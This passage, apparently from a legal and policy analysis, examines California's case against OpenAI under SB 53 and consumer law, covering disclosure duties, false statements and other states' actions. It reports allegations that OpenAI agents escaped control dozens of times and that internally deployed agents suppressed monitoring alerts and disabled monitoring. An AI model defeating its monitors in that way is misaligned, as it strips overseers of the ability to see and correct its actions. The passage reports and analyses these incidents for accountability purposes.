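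Vague wording helps the developer here. If the framework had promised that staff would review every alert from a test environment within 24 hours, the state could check OpenAI's logs against that promise. If OpenAI's internal policies are more exact than the published framework, the allegation that it ignored them may be easier to prove, but breaking a policy outside the framework does not in itself violate SB 53.

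#### Incidents that OpenAI did not publish

If OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and disclosed only some of those cases, the omission is not automatically a false statement. The clause does not require a developer to announce every incident, and some of OpenAI's silence may have been ordinary caution while it investigated. A misleading account of the incidents it did disclose would be different. For example, if staff knew of 80 incidents, it would be false to introduce a list of ten with "these are the incidents we have found," but not with "here are some examples."

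On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. The state can now compare OpenAI's later disclosures with that promise. The promise could be a false statement about how OpenAI manages risk if the company already knew of dozens of incidents and had no plan to publish them, but it could be honest if the company was still working through them.

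Some incidents may also have triggered SB 53's separate reporting duty. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That may fit the law's category of a model deceiving its developer to defeat oversight, but incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

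### Disclosures that become evidence

California based part of its case on OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites the October report on disabled monitoring and research the company published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI did not have to publish a general research finding in that form. A cautious lawyer at another developer might well conclude that it is better not to publish such research.

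This supports the argument that liability makes companies say less. But the state accuses OpenAI of giving reassurances that those findings contradict and of withholding information about other incidents, not of deception for publishing the findings. In its complaint, according to the Associated Press, the state blames OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for the fact that nobody knows the full extent of its violations. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar suit would gain most by making fewer reassuring claims, or by checking them against its own research before publishing them. Cutting the research would remove some evidence but expose the company to the complaint about transparency.

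### Other enforcement

California does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53 itself, and nobody can enforce New York's law until 2027. Both of the Midas Project's accusations remain unproven. California's attorney general could still act on them, because filing a suit under older laws does not prevent a later one under SB 53.

According to TheWrap, Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic over safety concerns, in addition to its inquiry into OpenAI. He did not say that either inquiry was about SB 53.

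Officials in other states have also relied on general consumer law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether its safety controls violated the state's consumer-protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers. Those cases are not about catastrophic risk, so the false-statement clauses have little bearing on them.
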